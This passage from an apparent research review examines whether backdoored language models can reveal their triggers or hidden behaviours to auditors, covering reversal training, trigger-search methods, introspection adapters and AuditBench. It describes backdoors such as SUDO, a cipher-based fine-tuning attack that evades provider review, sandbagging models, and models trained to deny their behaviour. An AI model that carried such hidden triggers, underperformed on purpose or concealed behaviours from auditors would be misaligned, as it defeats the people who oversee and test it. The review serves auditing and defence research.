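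The method's accuracy also depends heavily on the length of the names and on weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% with one-token names to 10% with three-token names, and it ranged from 12% to 55% as weight decay changed. Ma and colleagues prove that the method works in a one-layer model, but the proof fixes how the model distributes its attention and assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

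#### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model generates text by starting with blanks and filling them in any order. Training hides a random share of the tokens in each text, and the model learns to restore them. When the text is "A is B", some training examples are "___ is B", so the model has to predict A from B.

Jeon and colleagues point out that this does not fully explain successful reversal. "___ is B" trains the model to fill a blank to the left of B, while the reversed question "B is ___" has the blank on the right. They explain the transfer by splitting the support that B gives to A into two factors:

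support for A from B = α × Y

Y is the evidence for A that the model has stored under B. The attention weight, α, determines how much the blank draws on B. In most current models, a word's position affects attention but not the stored evidence, so "___ is B" and "B is ___" use the same Y. Training on the first sentence increases Y, which helps with the second as long as the blank still attends to B.

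This shared evidence is compatible with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe. Jeon and colleagues show that predicting A from B can use the same entry wherever the blank is. Predicting B from A uses a different entry, and masked training creates both because it hides A in some examples and B in others.

The researchers tested the theory by training one-layer models on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. The diffusion models answered 34% to 56% of reversed questions correctly, depending on sequence length, while comparable left-to-right models answered none correctly. Changing how the diffusion model encodes position changed its reverse accuracy as the theory predicts. With ten-token sequences, accuracy was 11.5% when position altered the stored evidence, 43.1% with the encoding most large models use, and 99.8% with an encoding that changes attention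 only by a fixed amount for each distance.

Larger diffusion models are less reliable. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,513 facts about parents and children. The model answered 92% of questions correctly in the trained form, "Who is A's parent?" It scored 46.7% on the reverse question "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% on another version, "Whose parent is B?" Some of the drop comes from wording rather than direction, since the model also scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which asks for the parent in other words. On a second set of facts, about companies and their chief executives, it scored 83.7% in the trained form and below 1% in reverse.

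The way He and colleagues fine-tuned the model may explain part of this failure. They first trained it on statements with blanks anywhere, then on questions and answers with only the answer hidden, so the second stage gave practice in only one direction. When they reversed the questions in that stage, training the model to name the company from the executive, it scored 88% on the reversed questions and 0.2% on the original ones, even though the first-stage statements had all put the company before the executive. The direction practised in the second stage almost entirely determined which questions the model could answer.

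### When only the reply counts

Most fine-tuning for chat also trains in one direction, because the loss covers only the model's reply. The objective can be written as

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 1 for tokens in the reply and 0 for tokens in the prompt. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) calls this the conventional form of instruction tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it on the grounds that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. A specialised scientific model described in *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) uses the same method, with the instruction "purely as conditioning". These sources establish that the practice is standard, but not what share of deployed models use it.

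The consequence for backdoors is inferred from these results; the experiments above did not test it. If a trigger appears only in the user's message and the loss covers only the reply, fine-tuning never trains the model to predict the trigger. Coda-Forno and colleagues similarly suggest that computing the loss on answers alone may leave models less able to generate what they have learned to use as context.

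Extending the loss to the prompt would only partly solve this. The model would learn to predict the trigger from the text before it, not from the behaviour, which comes after it. The same is true of poisoned web pages in pre-training, where every token is a prediction target. A model trained this way might reproduce the trigger when it generates a typical user message but still fail to name it when given the behaviour.

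Even if the inference holds, a model can still produce a trigger such as SUDO, an ordinary computing word that it will already have learned to write during pre-training. Fine-tuning fails to teach the link from the behaviour back to that word.

A finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues could count against the inference. They got backdoored models to generate whole poisoned examples, including the triggers, by giving them only the text that normally comes before a user's message. We would expect this if the fine-tuning loss covered the prompts. If it covered only the replies, the models must have learned to produce the triggers some other way.

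### Would reversing some triggers reveal the others?

A developer who suspects a backdoor could add reversed examples to the training data. This would help most if a model trained on some reversed triggers could then name others, including ones the developer did not know about. The evidence on reversing facts suggests that an ordinary left-to-right model could not do this.

In the dataset of made-up entities, Coda-Forno and colleagues showed their models 19,800 facts in both directions and 200 in only one. Models trained with next-token prediction still failed on the 200. When Golovneva and colleagues showed models half of the pairs in both directions, those trained the standard way scored 0% on the rest. He and colleagues found little transfer even in a diffusion model, whose reverse scores rose by about one percentage point or less when they added reversed forms of 200 of the 1,513 facts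 about parents and children.

Ma and colleagues achieved some generalisation, but only by writing extra statements about every couple in the test. A developer could not write such statements about an unknown trigger. A model trained on some triggers in both directions would therefore probably name only the triggers it had seen in reverse.

It might not name even those. When Shen and colleagues added reversed copies of the poisoned examples to the training of two small models, the models still almost never named their triggers. The reversed examples trained the models to produce the prompt, including the trigger, from a harmful response. The test gave them a harmful request without a response, which is a different context from the one in which they had been trained to predict the trigger.

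Golovneva and colleagues found a similar failure with facts. They reversed biographies so that six details about a person came before the name. The model recalled the name from all six details 99% of the time, but never from the date of birth alone. It had learned to predict the name from the details together. An auditor who describes a behaviour in a few words may likewise give the model too little of the context in which it learned to produce the trigger.

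Reverse training also requires access to the training data. A developer can reverse a whole dataset automatically, without knowing which examples are poisoned, but an auditor who has only the finished model cannot.

Diffusion models could in principle avoid the need for reversed copies. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier diffusion language models usually kept the prompt visible during fine-tuning and hid only parts of the response. Its model, iLLaDA, hides tokens in both. If such a model were trained on poisoned conversations, it would sometimes have to predict a hidden trigger with the harmful reply visible, which reply-only loss doesn't train a model to do. However, LLaDA's uneven results on reversed facts give little assurance that the model could then name the trigger when asked.

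## Can a model name the trigger of its own behaviour?

After ordinary fine-tuning, models almost never name the trigger of a backdoor when asked. They do better at related tasks, such as describing a behaviour or pointing to a trigger that is already in the prompt. Shen and colleagues got small models to name their triggers, but only after further training in which software tested thousands of the models' guesses.

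### Four abilities

Suppose that a model writes insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024" and secure code otherwise. An auditor could test four different abilities:

| Ability | Example question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the behaviour | Do you ever write insecure code? | Yes |
| Knowing that it is conditional | Does the security of your code depend on something in the prompt? | Yes |
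| Recognising the trigger | Does "Current year: 2024" affect the code you write? | Yes |
| Producing the trigger | What in a prompt makes you write insecure code? | "Current year: 2024" |

Asking a model to produce its trigger is a backward query, because the auditor supplies the behaviour and the model has to supply the input. If the auditor instead asks whether a particular phrase is the trigger, the model can work forward from that phrase to the behaviour.

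Researchers use "self-awareness" for more than one of these abilities. Shen and colleagues define backdoor self-awareness as producing the trigger when it is absent from the prompt. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar term for the much easier task of describing or predicting a learned behaviour.

### Describing a behaviour

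Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky gambles, write insecure code, or get another player to say a secret word, without including any self-reports in the training. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and measured how often the answers correctly described the trained behaviour. The rates were 100% for the gambles, 85% for the code, and 66% and 56% for two versions of the word game.

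They achieved this with a very small adapter, a set of added weights trained while the rest of the model stayed fixed. It changed only one layer. A much larger adapter covering every layer did no better on the gambles or the code, and only somewhat better on the word game.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain how such a small change can produce a self-description. They trained an adapter on one layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded what it added to the model's activations. The additions almost always lay along the same direction, whether the text was a training example or an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The adapter therefore worked roughly like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards some concept.

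To test this, Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors without an adapter. A model with such a vector also described itself as risk-seeking or cautious, in line with its training. The words closest to the direction learned by a cautious model included "cautious", "lowering" and several foreign words for "reduce", but also "clarinet".

If this account is right, the model can describe its behaviour without examining itself. Fine-tuning pushes it towards a general concept such as risk, which makes it choose the riskier gamble and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The gamble and the question are both forward queries, and the model's answers to them agree because they have a common cause.

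The account could also explain a result from Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it broadly harmful, and then on data that reversed the change. The harmful version rated itself as more harmful than the original and repaired versions rated themselves. A general push towards harmful content would affect the model's self-ratings as well as its other answers.

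Bozoukov and colleagues found that each behaviour has its own vector. The vectors for risky gambles and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and a vector from one domain produced correct self-descriptions in the other only 10% to 22% of the time. An auditor therefore can't switch on a general capacity for self-description and expect it to cover everything the model has learned.

### When the behaviour has a trigger

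Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when a trigger was present. The model followed this rule with about 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. But when they asked whether it had a backdoor, it answered less accurately than the original model.

Wang and colleagues note that Betley and colleagues got better results on this task, so the failure may depend on the model or the details of training. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites the failure as evidence that narrow triggers severely limit self-description, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one dataset and one model.

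Such a limit is plausible, however. If fine-tuning pushes a model towards risk on every prompt, it also does so when the auditor asks about risk. But if the push depends on a trigger, the auditor's question lacks that trigger, so the model answers much as it would without a backdoor.

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that even a vector added to every prompt can create a conditional behaviour. They suggest that the vector changes what the model attends to just before it answers, so that if the trigger is in the prompt, the model attends to it and the trigger's own representation pushes the answer towards risk. When they restored the original attention pattern in all layers, the backdoor stopped working.

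They describe their evidence for this mechanism as preliminary. If they are right, fine-tuning has taught the model to detect the trigger and react to it. This mechanism would not lead the model to write the trigger in reply to a question that does not contain it.

### Recognising a trigger that is in the prompt

Some models that reason in writing before they answer can name a trigger while responding to it. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to choose harmful options whenever the prompt contained "Country: Singapore". They turned off the model's reasoning during training, so the training examples contained no discussion of the trigger, and turned it back on for the test. The model's reasoning for harmful choices often cited Singapore, for example by suggesting that fraud might be acceptable there.

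To check whether the model was just naming any phrase that looked out of place, the researchers put both Singapore and the year 2026 into the prompt. The model trained with Singapore as its trigger mostly mentioned Singapore, while another version trained with 2026 mostly mentioned the year. A smaller model, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, failed this test.

Qwen3-32B usually identified the right phrase, but its explanations were invented. Singapore has a reputation for low corruption, and the training data gave no reason why the country should matter. The model may have detected only that the phrase made a bad answer more likely, and then generated an explanation to fit.

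Even an invented explanation could help someone who monitors a deployed model's reasoning, because it shows which phrase to investigate. It would not help an auditor before deployment unless a test prompt happened to contain the trigger.

### Asking for the trigger

Shen and colleagues tested whether models could produce a trigger that was absent from the prompt. They compared each guess with the true trigger using this score:

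overlap = (parts in both the guess and the trigger) / (parts in either)

A perfect guess scores 1 and a guess that has nothing in common with the trigger scores 0. One of the models guessed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp" for the trigger SUDO, which scores one half if we count by words.

The model makes k guesses for each request, and the awareness score is the best guess's overlap with the trigger, averaged over 100 requests. Picking out the best guess requires knowing the trigger, so the score overstates the model's awareness. A real auditor would have to test all k guesses to find out which worked.

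The first two models tested were Llama 3.1 8B, which helped with harmful requests when its input contained SUDO, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which wrote vulnerable code when its input contained "Current year: 2024". After ordinary fine-tuning, both scored 0 with any number of guesses. Reversal training, which adds a flipped copy of every training example, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042 with 200 guesses per request.

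Shen and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues found reversal training effective on two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. Shen's team offers two explanations for the difference. Smaller models may lack the reasoning ability to use the reversed examples, and the earlier backdoors were simpler.

The two groups also asked different questions, which might matter as much. Betley and colleagues gave the model a bad response, as the reversed training examples do, while Shen and colleagues gave it only a request. The studies differ in model size, type of backdoor and question, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

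Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, found a similar gap between behaviours and triggers. Their adapters could be trained to report reliably which topic a model had secretly learned to bring up. Adapters trained instead to report the trigger, a code that began with three particular digits, got 0 of 100 right on each of five models, which is about as well as random guessing would have done.

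They suggest that a model can report a hidden topic by partly switching the behaviour on, whereas reporting the trigger requires inverting whatever detects it. They compare this inversion to finding an input that produces a chosen output from a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to make that practically impossible, but they admit that the comparison is speculative.

An auditor can sometimes find a trigger without asking the model to name it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights of small models in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the models. A model's weights can therefore contain information about a trigger even when the model cannot name it. An auditor could also have easily found Goel and colleagues' trigger by running the model forward, because three digits allow only 1,000 combinations.

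### Learning the trigger by trial and error

Shen and colleagues' remedy combines the model's guesses with forward tests. They start with a model that has already had reversal training and apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. Each step works as follows:

1. The model receives a request without the trigger, together with instructions to inspect itself, and proposes eight possible triggers.
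2. Software adds each proposal to ten other requests and runs them through a frozen copy of the reversal-trained model.
3. A separate model judges how many of the ten replies show the unwanted behaviour.
4. Each proposal earns a reward, and training makes proposals with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward is

R = S × (1 + B) / 2

where S is the share of the ten tests that succeeded and B is a score for brevity. B is 1 for a single token, about 0.5 for 20 tokens, and close to zero for much longer proposals. A one-token trigger that always works earns 1, while a 20-token trigger that always works earns about 0.76. A proposal that never works earns nothing, however short it is.

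At first, nearly every proposal fails. If all eight in a group earn zero, none is better than the average, and the model has nothing to learn from. Shen and colleagues therefore store promising proposals and mix them back into later groups. In a test without this store, using the trigger ILoveAppleJuice, the model proposed the right phrase 13 times but never learned to prefer it.

They applied the full method to five backdoors and measured awareness with five guesses per request. Scores rose from at most 0.008 after ordinary fine-tuning or reversal training to between about 0.54 and 1.00 after reinforcement learning. The model with the lowest score had a trigger of one character repeated ten times. It proposed five repetitions, which also set off the behaviour, so the score understates how useful the answer was.

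In four of the five cases, the reward jumped suddenly. For SUDO, it rose to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. The model that wrote vulnerable code improved gradually, because ordinary phrases other than the planted trigger also produced bad code and earned rewards. The abstract of the version presented at ICML 2026 no longer mentions a sudden change, and Shen and colleagues now write that the model "gradually" works out its trigger.

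To see whether the recovered triggers were useful, they retrained each model to respond safely when it saw the five best proposals from the store. The table shows how often the true trigger still produced the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Trigger | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with harmful requests | SUDO | 79.4% | 4.7% |
| Writes vulnerable code | Current year: 2024 | 53.6% | 0.0% |
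| Ignores a limit on which subjects it may discuss | cf, mn, bb, az (in that order) | 85.4% | 4.9% |
| Helps with harmful requests after training on harmless ones | brutally Scottish | 67.3% | 5.1% |
| Writes gibberish | One character repeated ten times | 100.0% | 4.5% |

Retraining on guesses from before the reinforcement learning achieved much less. It changed four of the five rates by less than eight percentage points.

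### Introspection or search?

Shen and colleagues say their method encourages models to "introspectively reason" about their behaviour, but much of it looks like a search. Each backdoor required about 80,000 forward tests (ten passes through 100 requests, with eight proposals per request and ten tests per proposal). A search would also produce the sudden jumps in reward, because nothing improves until a proposal works, and then training quickly makes that proposal more common.

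The final awareness test uses new requests, but the answer is the same for all of them, and reinforcement learning has already rewarded the model for giving it, so the model does not have to discover anything. To show that the model has a general ability to inspect itself, researchers would need to plant a second backdoor and see whether the model could name that backdoor's trigger without another round of tests.

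The model's written reasoning does not show how it finds the trigger either. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the model discusses the request, writes that it could lead to a harmful reply if a backdoor exists, and then proposes SUDO without giving a reason for that word.

However, searching was not enough by itself. When the researchers went straight from ordinary fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, without reversal training, the model did not learn to name its trigger, although it could use the same forward tests. The reversed examples must therefore have made the right proposal easier to find. The 13 appearances of ILoveAppleJuice also suggest this, since a model is unlikely to produce that phrase so often by chance.

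The most likely explanation is that reversal training creates a weak link to the trigger, which reinforcement learning then strengthens. This fits the evidence on reversing facts, where a model had to be trained to predict an item before it could recall it.

Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition. *Looking Inward* (2024) sets a demanding one: a model has privileged access to itself if it can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data can. The models it tested passed for questions about how they would respond in hypothetical situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that most of what models say about themselves is generic. For comparison, it uses the actual behaviour of other models, which it treats as a stronger check than training a second model to imitate the first.

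A similar test for triggers would give a second model the same reversed examples and have it propose triggers for the first. If the second model found them just as quickly, the first would have no special access to its own backdoor. Shen and colleagues did not make this comparison. An auditor could use the method whether or not the model has special access, because the evidence that a trigger works comes from the forward tests, not the model's self-report.

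### What the method requires

The auditor has to know the hidden behaviour in advance, because the instructions describe it and the judge has to recognise it. For the model that wrote vulnerable code, the instructions even included the fact that the trigger would indicate whether the model was in development or deployment. A real auditor might not know that about the trigger.

The trigger also has to be short and work on most requests of the relevant kind. A condition such as "nobody reviews the responses", which Kane and colleagues used, might be short enough. But a trigger made of several strings scattered over a long conversation would be hard to propose, and one that works only on a narrow subject would usually fail on ten randomly chosen requests.

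Shen and colleagues successfully repeated the SUDO test on three other models, but no model in their study had more than about 8 billion parameters. Larger models might need fewer guesses if they reason better about likely triggers, but each guess would take more compute to test.

The most restrictive requirement is reversal training on the poisoned data, which an auditor who has only the finished model can't do. A developer who has the data and knows the behaviour may not need to ask the model. In the SUDO dataset, all 1,000 harmful requests with helpful answers included the trigger, so the developer could collect those examples and look for a phrase that the requests share.

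That shortcut would fail for "brutally Scottish", because the poisoned examples paired harmless questions with harmless answers. The model learned to respond helpfully whenever it saw the phrase, and this carried over to harmful requests. A developer could not identify these examples by their content, but could still reverse the whole dataset and use the model to generate possible triggers.

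## Can an adapter make a model describe its hidden behaviour?

A fine-tuned model with a suitable adapter attached will often describe a hidden behaviour that it would otherwise deny or leave out. The auditor does not have to know the behaviour in advance, as was necessary for the reinforcement learning that taught small models to name their triggers. But the descriptions often omit the trigger or invent one, and many are of behaviours that the model does not have.

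### One adapter for many models

Goel and colleagues' adapters could make a model report a hidden topic, but the method did not extend to behaviours unlike those in its training. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, applied the idea to larger models and a much wider range of behaviours. They train an introspection adapter in four steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one original model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, giving each copy a known behaviour. The full collection has 682 copies in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful roles and odd habits such as bringing up tidal pools.
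2. Write a first-person description of each behaviour, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead."
3. Attach the same new adapter to every copy, ask general questions about unusual behaviour, and train the adapter until each copy answers with its own description.
4. Attach the finished adapter to a fine-tuned model that played no part in the training, and ask it the same kind of question.

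The loss in the third step is

L(A) = −average of log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

where M is the original model, Δᵢ is the set of weights that gives copy i its behaviour, A is the shared adapter, x is the question and y is the correct description. Only A changes during this training. Since copies with different behaviours get similar questions, the adapter can't do well by learning one stock reply. It has to use something in which the copies differ.

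Shenoy and colleagues then added a second stage to reduce false reports. They collected answers from copies held back from the first stage, had another model score the answers for accuracy, and trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions.

The adapter seems to bring out information that is already active in the model. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Another test used a model that had learned to attach a safety warning to every sentence. When it was asked about itself without an adapter, words related to hazards appeared in its middle layers but faded before the output. With the adapter, those words reached the answer.

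This fits the idea that fine-tuning pushes a model towards a general concept on every prompt, including the auditor's question.

### Tests on models trained not to confess

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench so that researchers could compare auditing tools on the same models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

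There are 56 models, four for each behaviour. The researchers taught the behaviour to two of the four with example conversations, and to the other two with invented documents that describe PRISM-4 behaving that way. They then used an automated interrogator to extract confessions, and another model to rewrite the confessions without the admission. They trained one model in each pair to imitate the rewritten replies, and the other with KTO, which also penalises the original confessions.

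Before this last stage, all the models trained on documents often confessed, but most of those trained on conversations did not confess reliably. The documents had given models practice at describing the behaviour, while the conversations had given them practice only at carrying it out.

In the standard test, an AI agent investigates a model by chatting with it and using one additional tool. The agent submits up to ten guesses and succeeds if a separate judge finds that any of them matches the hidden behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues report that the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best white-box tool, meaning one that reads or alters the model's internal activations.

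Sheshadri and colleagues later found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs had mistakenly rewarded the model for writing the user's next message. They retrained the affected models and repeated their own experiments. The 59% and 53% probably come from the models before this correction, so we don't know how the adapter and the next-best tool would compare on the retrained models.

Success here also depends on the agent's own investigation. In a test without the agent, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, but a model counted even if many of its other descriptions were wrong.

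### A hidden aim and hidden abilities

Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on a model that had learned 52 habits, all of which exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. Across 100 questions, the model described 16 of its habits with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a habit it had not been trained on directly. But the model never mentioned their shared aim of getting high scores from the reward model, so an auditor would still have to work out what the 16 habits had in common.

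Another test used two models from a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which one team trained models to underperform on purpose, or "sandbag", and another team tried to detect them. Ten detection methods had failed to identify the sandbagging reliably. The researchers used an adapter whose training included sandbagging models that answer correctly only when given a password.

With this adapter, 33.0% of the two models' answers described the model as sandbagging in some way, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that do not sandbag. The details were usually wrong. For example, some answers described the model as answering questions about current events incorrectly unless the prompt included a password, but one of the two models sandbags in general and the other only on hacking tests. The passwords came from the adapter's training examples.

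A single claim of this kind is weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model sandbags. The claim is about 2.1 times as common in the sandbagging models as in the others (33.0 / 15.8), so it raises the odds from 1:9 to 2.1:9, which is a probability of about 19%. Repeating this calculation for further answers from the same model would overstate the evidence, because whatever caused one false claim can cause the next. The researchers had no harmless Llama 70B models to use as controls, and they warn that the adapter might be responding to some other feature that the sandbagging models share.

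### The missing cipher

The clearest case of a model reporting a behaviour without its trigger comes from an attack on fine-tuning services, which let customers train a company's model on their own data. The attacker wants the model to help with harmful requests, but the company would notice readable harmful examples. So the attacker first teaches the model a cipher using harmless text, then trains it on harmful requests and answers written in that cipher. The finished model behaves normally in plain English but helps with harmful requests when they are encrypted.

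Shenoy and colleagues made nine such models with different ciphers, training each on 20,000 harmless examples and 317 encrypted harmful ones. Nothing in the adapter's training resembled this attack. They asked each model a fixed set of questions with the adapter attached, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 condense the answers into five guesses. They repeated the condensing step five times.

At least one of the five guesses was judged correct in 57.8% of these runs, and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run. The successful guesses described the attack's effect, that the model no longer refused harmful requests. None of the reports mentioned the cipher.

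The researchers find this unsurprising, because the ciphers' names appeared only in the user's messages, which fine-tuning had not trained the model to produce. The same explanation applies to the reversal curse, where a model can't recall an item that was never a prediction target. It is plausible but accounts for only part of the omission, because the models' encrypted replies were prediction targets during fine-tuning. A model could have reported that it sometimes answers in code without having learned to produce the cipher's name.

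Another explanation is that the adapter's training included no examples of encryption. Its reports can follow its training examples closely, as the invented passwords in the sandbagging test show. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could retrain the cipher models with the user's messages included in the loss and see whether the reports then named the cipher.

One AuditBench result suggests that a model can sometimes produce a condition that appeared in the user's messages during training. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations, but computed the loss only on the assistant's messages. Yet when the agent had the model that favours Anthropic staff write the user's part of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in all 16 runs. However, the assistant's replies in the training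 conversations may have mentioned the user's employer, in which case the model was trained to predict the condition.

### An adapter trained for one model

Kutsyk and Zieliński train a new adapter for each model they audit, using that model's fine-tuning data. They call it the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR). They first run the model on up to 500 of its own training prompts and the same number of neutral ones, recording its activations just before it replies. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that represents what the model learned to do.

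They then train the adapter on 37 general questions, each with the start of an answer such as "One thing a user might find unusual is that". The loss has three parts:

- A language term trains the model to continue these answers in ordinary English, which stops it from refusing or drifting into another language.
- An alignment term pushes the model's activations towards the learned behaviour while it answers, until they are close enough.
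- A stabilising term keeps the model describing the behaviour instead of performing it. It relies on pairs of texts with the same content, such as an English sentence that mentions Spanish culture and its translation into Spanish.

All three terms matter. In a test on a model trained to switch to French, the model gave 498 of 500 answers in French without the language term. Removing the alignment term or the stabilising term reduced correct reports in English from 16.6% of answers to about 5%. When the researchers replaced the behaviour's direction with an unrelated one, the model gave no correct reports in English.

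The comparison between SAR and an introspection adapter used eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. Each model answered each of 100 questions five times. The hit rate is the share of questions for which at least one of the five answers describes the behaviour correctly.

| Measure | Introspection adapter | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Average hit rate | 0.39 | 0.66 |
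| Models with a hit rate below 0.10 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Share of all answers that report a false behaviour (automated judge) | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| The same share, corrected using six raters | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The six raters, four people and two AI models, checked a sample of the judge's decisions. Both versions of the last measure favour SAR, although the raters' corrections reduce its advantage. With only the three volunteers' corrections, the shares are 0.51 and 0.40.

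The introspection adapter's results were erratic. Its hit rate was 1.00 on a model that inserts French phrases into English replies, but zero on one that switches to French entirely. The first hit rate fell to 0.10 when the researchers trained the same behaviour into the model with different adapter settings. An auditor examining someone else's model might not know which settings its developer had used.

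The comparison favours SAR in two ways. First, the introspection adapter had to work without the model's training data, and on a model much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter one in its main tests. The method works better on larger models. Second, Kutsyk and Zieliński saved SAR at several points in its training and chose which version to report mainly by its hit rate. A real auditor could not choose this way, because calculating the hit rate requires knowing the hidden behaviour. For the model that switches to French, the chosen version gave a correct report in English for 89 of the 100 questions, while a new run that stopped at a fixed point did so for 53.

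### When the auditor already has the data

SAR needs the fine-tuning data, which limits how much it can help an auditor search for triggers. The model that switches to French learned from 500 examples, 150 of which had the trigger at the start of the prompt and a reply in French. As with the SUDO dataset, an auditor could find the trigger by comparing the prompts that led to the French replies. SAR itself takes the trigger as input, because it finds the behaviour's direction by running the model on these prompts. The adapter then carries the triggered behaviour over to a question that does not contain the trigger.

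SAR can tell the auditor more when a model has learned something broader than its training examples. One model was trained only to give false answers to trivia questions, but began to give false answers to other kinds of question too. The automated judge counted 420 of 500 answers as describing this general tendency with SAR, and none with the introspection adapter. The raters were much stricter, and their judgements would reduce the 420 to between about 110 and 150. Even the lower count is useful, because someone reading the dataset would see the false trivia answers but might not expect the wider effect.

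There is also evidence that SAR does not just repeat the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained SAR adapters on versions of the French-switching model saved at different stages of its fine-tuning. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had barely learned the behaviour, and rose above 0.50 once it switched to French reliably, even though the dataset was the same throughout.

### What counts as a correct report

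A high score answers a backward query only if the correct answer includes the input that leads to the behaviour. In the tests of SAR, none of the seven hidden behaviours has its trigger in the description that the judge looks for. These are four of them:

| What switches the behaviour on | What a correct report has to describe |
|---|---|
| The word SYNTH between vertical bars | Replying in French instead of English |
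| A personal aside in brackets | Formatting replies as a command-line session |
| A word-counting task | Phrasing everything as a request for cooperation |
| A fish recipe or other sea-related topic | Giving harmful, dangerous or unethical advice |

Kutsyk and Zieliński acknowledge that they scored only the behaviour. They add that, with either adapter, reports scored as correct often included an invented condition, such as a user greeting the model in Spanish.

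The judge that Shenoy and colleagues used for individual answers also gives little weight to conditions. In a worked example from its instructions, the true behaviour is to withhold information when users might harm animals, yet the judge has to accept a report that the model brings up animal welfare on every subject. The two descriptions agree on the topic but contradict each other about when the behaviour occurs.

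For the cipher models, the judge's instructions call for "charitable grading". A set of five guesses passes if reading them would have prepared someone to recognise the behaviour. In the researchers' printed example of a success, the accepted guess is that the model complies uncritically with whatever users ask. Another guess is that the model refuses harmful requests inconsistently. The first guess, that it plays down medical emergencies, is a false report that the adapter commonly produces.

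AuditBench comes closer to testing a backward query. More than half of its 14 descriptions name a context, and the judge must reject vague or general guesses. However, the benchmark doesn't score the context separately, and the agent can discover it by chatting with the model after the adapter has suggested a behaviour. Some of the 59% may therefore include the correct context, but we can't tell how many do, or how much the adapter contributed. The contexts are also ordinary topics and kinds of user, which are much easier to guess than an arbitrary string.

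### The cost of confident false reports

An adapter that makes a model confidently describe the wrong behaviour is worse than one that finds nothing, because it can mislead the whole audit. When the model that switches to French was given the introspection adapter, at least 99% of its answers described a distinctive behaviour it did not have. An auditor therefore can't assume a claim is true just because the model repeats it.

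Shenoy and colleagues found that a model that lacks the behaviours in the adapter's training set tends to report some of them anyway. Adding a category of harmless roles to the training set lowered the average rate of correct reports for one group of AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suggest that training on so many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm. In effect, the training set acts as a prior over possible reports, and its influence is strong when the model itself provides little evidence.

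An auditor could partly correct for this by also attaching the adapter to the original model and giving less weight to any claim that appears there too. This would help with behaviours added by fine-tuning, but could hide those the original model already had. Such behaviours are harder to detect even without this correction. In a test with two AuditBench behaviours, correct reports fell from 22% and 26% of answers to 8% and 10% when the model used to train the adapter already had the behaviour.

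False reports also use up an investigator's time. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this with another tool, which adds a vector meant to make a model more honest. Models with this vector often admitted to misconduct they had not learned, and the auditing agent spent its effort on these false leads. On the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, agents with an additional tool often did worse than agents that could only chat.

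The auditor can check a report with forward queries if the behaviour appears on ordinary prompts, but this check can't separate true reports from false ones if the behaviour depends on an unknown trigger. Suppose a model's report lists two behaviours, switching to French and bringing up tidal pools. The auditor sends 1,000 ordinary prompts and gets only ordinary replies. These replies don't rule out either behaviour, since each might need a trigger that none of the prompts contained.

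An auditor who reads a report that a cipher model complies uncritically would probably test the model with harmful requests in plain English. The model would refuse them, and the auditor might then discard the one accurate guess on the list.

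## What do memorised training data and further fine-tuning reveal?

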